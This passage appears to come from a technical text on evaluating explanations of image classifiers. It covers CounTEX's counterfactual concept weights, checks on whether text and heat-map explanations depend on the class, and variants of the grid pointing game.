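A small network $g$ maps the classifier's features $z$ into CLIP's space, and another network, $g_{\text{inv}}$, maps the result back. CounTEX then searches for a weight $w_k$ for each concept direction $v_k$:

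$$\min_w\; \mathrm{CE}\Big(F\big(g_{\text{inv}}(g(z)+\delta)\big),\,y\Big) + \alpha\big(\lVert w\rVert_1+\lVert w\rVert_2\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{MSE}(\delta), \qquad \delta = \sum_k w_k v_k$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which falls as the probability of the target $y$ rises. The second term favours short explanations, and the third is the mean squared size of the change $\delta$. The search stops once the prediction changes to the target. A positive weight means adding the concept, and a negative weight means removing it.

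Reducing the cross-entropy is the same as raising the target's log-probability, so CounTEX explains the target's margins over the other classes. It also uses the same list of concepts for every target. The main list has 1,197 entries, including colours, materials and scenes.

In one example, a linear classifier on CLIP's image features mistook a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros. With "hippopotamus" as the target, CounTEX gave "water" the highest weight and "field" the lowest. When Kim and colleagues used an image-editing model to replace the background with water, keeping the animal the same, the prediction changed to "hippopotamus". Most training pictures of rhinoceroses showed fields, while water was common in pictures of hippopotamuses.

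This example is stronger than the jay and the heron because the edited photograph is run through the whole classifier. However, the edit removes the field and adds water at the same time. A third version with a neutral background, such as sand, would show whether the field had caused the mistake or whether the water was needed to correct it. "Water" also names a change that corrects the mistake, not evidence the classifier detected in the original picture.

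The rankings contain some noise. In CounTEX's explanation of how to turn a correctly classified polar bear into a grizzly bear, the three concepts with the highest weights were "brown", "campsite" and "monastery". Mapping between the classifier's space and CLIP's may add further errors. For a ResNet-50, the normalised squared error of the mapping back from CLIP's space was 0.23, compared with 0.77 between different pictures of the same class. A user should therefore check that the prediction stays the same after mapping into CLIP's space and back, before adding any concepts.

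Kim and colleagues tested CounTEX on two datasets that list attributes for each class, such as stripes for zebras. They kept the attributes that only the original class or only the target class has, and measured how often CounTEX ranked an attribute of the target above one of the original. Random ranking would score 0.5. Across three classifiers and both datasets, CounTEX scored 0.73 to 0.81. An earlier method, CCE, which takes its directions from example pictures of each concept, scored 0.58 to 0.71.

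These results concern classes that the classifier didn't predict, but the correct answers depend only on the two classes and are the same for every photograph of a zebra. A method could score well by comparing the phrases with the class names and ignoring both the photograph and the classifier. The test shows that the explanations distinguish sensibly between classes, but it provides little evidence of whether they describe a particular decision.

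### Checks for dependence on the class

The simplest check is to explain two classes using the same image and phrase bank, then count how many top phrases the two explanations share. Matching phrases to the whole image always gives complete overlap, whereas two unrelated top-three lists from a bank of 260 phrases would share only about 0.03 phrases on average.

How much the lists should overlap depends on the classes. "Husky" and "wolf" should share evidence such as fur, while "cat" and "sofa" should share little. TEXTER's lists also vary by chance, so the user should repeat the explanation for the same class with new random crops and a new starting picture. Lists for different classes should overlap clearly less than lists from these repeated runs. This check doesn't help with the margin, because swapping the two classes only reverses its ranking.

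A method can also produce low overlap by ignoring the image and returning typical features of each class. The user can detect this by keeping the target class the same and changing the image. If every image gives the same phrases for "water snake", the explanation describes the class in general.

As a check, the user could ask about a class that is absent from the image, such as "submarine" for the photograph of the cat on the sofa, using a bank that includes phrases about submarines. The top phrase will probably be something like "periscope", so the check should compare the strength of the evidence, not the wording. For EZPC, that strength is the phrase's contribution, and for TEXTER it is the combined contribution of the six units before the optimisation.

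The influence score can fail this check. Suppose CLIP gives "periscope" a similarity of 0.70 to "submarine" and 0.12 to the photograph, and gives "submarine" a similarity of 0.15 to the photograph. The formula for CLIP then gives an influence of

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.12\times 0.15}{\sqrt{1-0.12^2}} \approx 0.69$$

In the earlier example, "striped fur" had an influence of only 0.645 on the "cat" score. The absent class has the higher value because influence measures what would raise a class's score rather than what is in the image.

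Heat maps need the same check, with one colour scale for all classes. If the software rescales each map to its own maximum, faint noise for an absent class can look like strong evidence. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a photograph showed horses, but no white ones. Grad-ECLIP highlighted nothing for "white" but marked the horses for "white horse". A clear map for a class name of several words may therefore reflect only the part of the name that matches the image.

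Ozdemir and colleagues report results for a related case, in which the concept is absent rather than the class. In their localisation test on the indigo bunting, the most active patch of EZPC's map for "a blue-gray body" lay on the bird in 96.7% of the photographs. For "a red face", which the bird lacks, the figure was only 1.7%. A patch chosen at random would land on the bird 2% of the time if the bird covered just one of the 49 patches, and most birds cover more. The map for "a red face" therefore seems to mark the background systematically, and a user could mistake this for evidence.

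One check removes the evidence for one class at a time, for example by covering or editing it, and records the effect on every class score. In an invented example, the classifier gives a photograph of a water snake a score of 12 for "stick insect" and 11 for "water snake".

| Evidence removed | Change in "stick insect" score | Change in "water snake" score |
|---|---|---|
| twigs | −3.0 | +0.1 |
| snake's body | −1.5 | −4.0 |

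Each explanation passes because removing a class's evidence lowers that class's score the most. Without the twigs, the scores are 9.0 and 11.1, so the classifier would choose the correct class. The snake's body supports both classes, but removing it increases the lead of "stick insect" from 1 to 3.5. If both explanations had just described the most prominent object, the two rows would look the same.

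The table should contain class scores rather than probabilities, which can be misleading. If these are the only two classes, removing the twigs raises the probability of "water snake" from 0.27 to 0.89, although its score rises by only 0.1. Covering any large area may also lower every score, so the user should subtract the average effect of covering random areas of the same size.

### The grid pointing game

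The grid pointing game tests whether heat maps depend on the class, using pictures whose evidence has a known location. The experimenter tiles pictures of different classes into a grid and asks for a map for each class in turn. Suppose the class in tile $i$ is the target, and let $H_k$ be the total positive heat that the map places on tile $k$. With $n^2$ tiles, the score for tile $i$ is its share of the total:

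$$L_i = \frac{H_i}{H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_{n^2}}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and a map that spreads its heat evenly over an $n$ by $n$ grid scores $1/n^2$, which is chance level. Class-agnostic methods such as raw attention and rollout also score $1/n^2$ on average. They produce the same map for every target, so the tiles' scores are shares of one total and add up to 1. On a 2 by 2 grid, the average is therefore 0.25.

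The usual pointing game checks whether the hottest point lies on the object. When a picture has one main object, a map that always marks the foreground does well whatever the target, so the test doesn't show whether the map depends on the target. Zhao and colleagues evaluated Grad-ECLIP this way. They also report that 60% of its heat fell within the object, compared with 44% for GAME and 40% for CLIP Surgery, but these numbers don't show that the maps would separate two objects in the same picture.

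*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) compared methods on 2 by 2 grids of ImageNet pictures that the classifier had recognised with at least 99% confidence. It tested two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method. Some apparent differences between methods largely vanished when the paper applied the methods to the same layer of the network. Grad-CAM, for example, usually explains only the last part of a network, which is an easier task than tracing a score back to the pixels.

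The grid score also depends on the classifier, as the earlier comparison of training losses showed, so a low score may result from how the classifier represents its classes, a weakness in the explanation method, or both.

Heat on the wrong tile isn't always an error, because the network processes the whole grid and a tile with one breed of dog can raise the score of another breed. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) repeats this warning. Rao and colleagues solve the problem with a stricter test called DiFull, which passes each tile through the network separately and gives it its own classification output. The other tiles then can't affect the score, so any heat on them must be an error. They also put the same class in two corners of the grid. A method that marks everything resembling the class, whether or not it affected the output,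 will mark both corners and fail.

*DCBM* (2024) adapts the grid game to a concept bottleneck model. It puts a test picture in a 2 by 2 grid with three random pictures from other classes, then uses Grad-CAM to check whether the concepts in the explanation are located in the test picture. A score of 0.25 is the chance level, not a lower bound as the paper describes it, since a map with all its heat on a wrong picture scores 0.

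A more natural version of the test uses photographs with several labelled objects. For these, Gairola and colleagues use the energy pointing game, which measures the share of positive heat inside the outline or box of the target class. On PASCAL VOC, it could test whether the heat moves from the person to the car when the user changes the target from "person" to "car". But objects in real photographs often appear together for a reason, so heat on the car may be faithful even when the target is "person", if the classifier has learned to associate cars with people.
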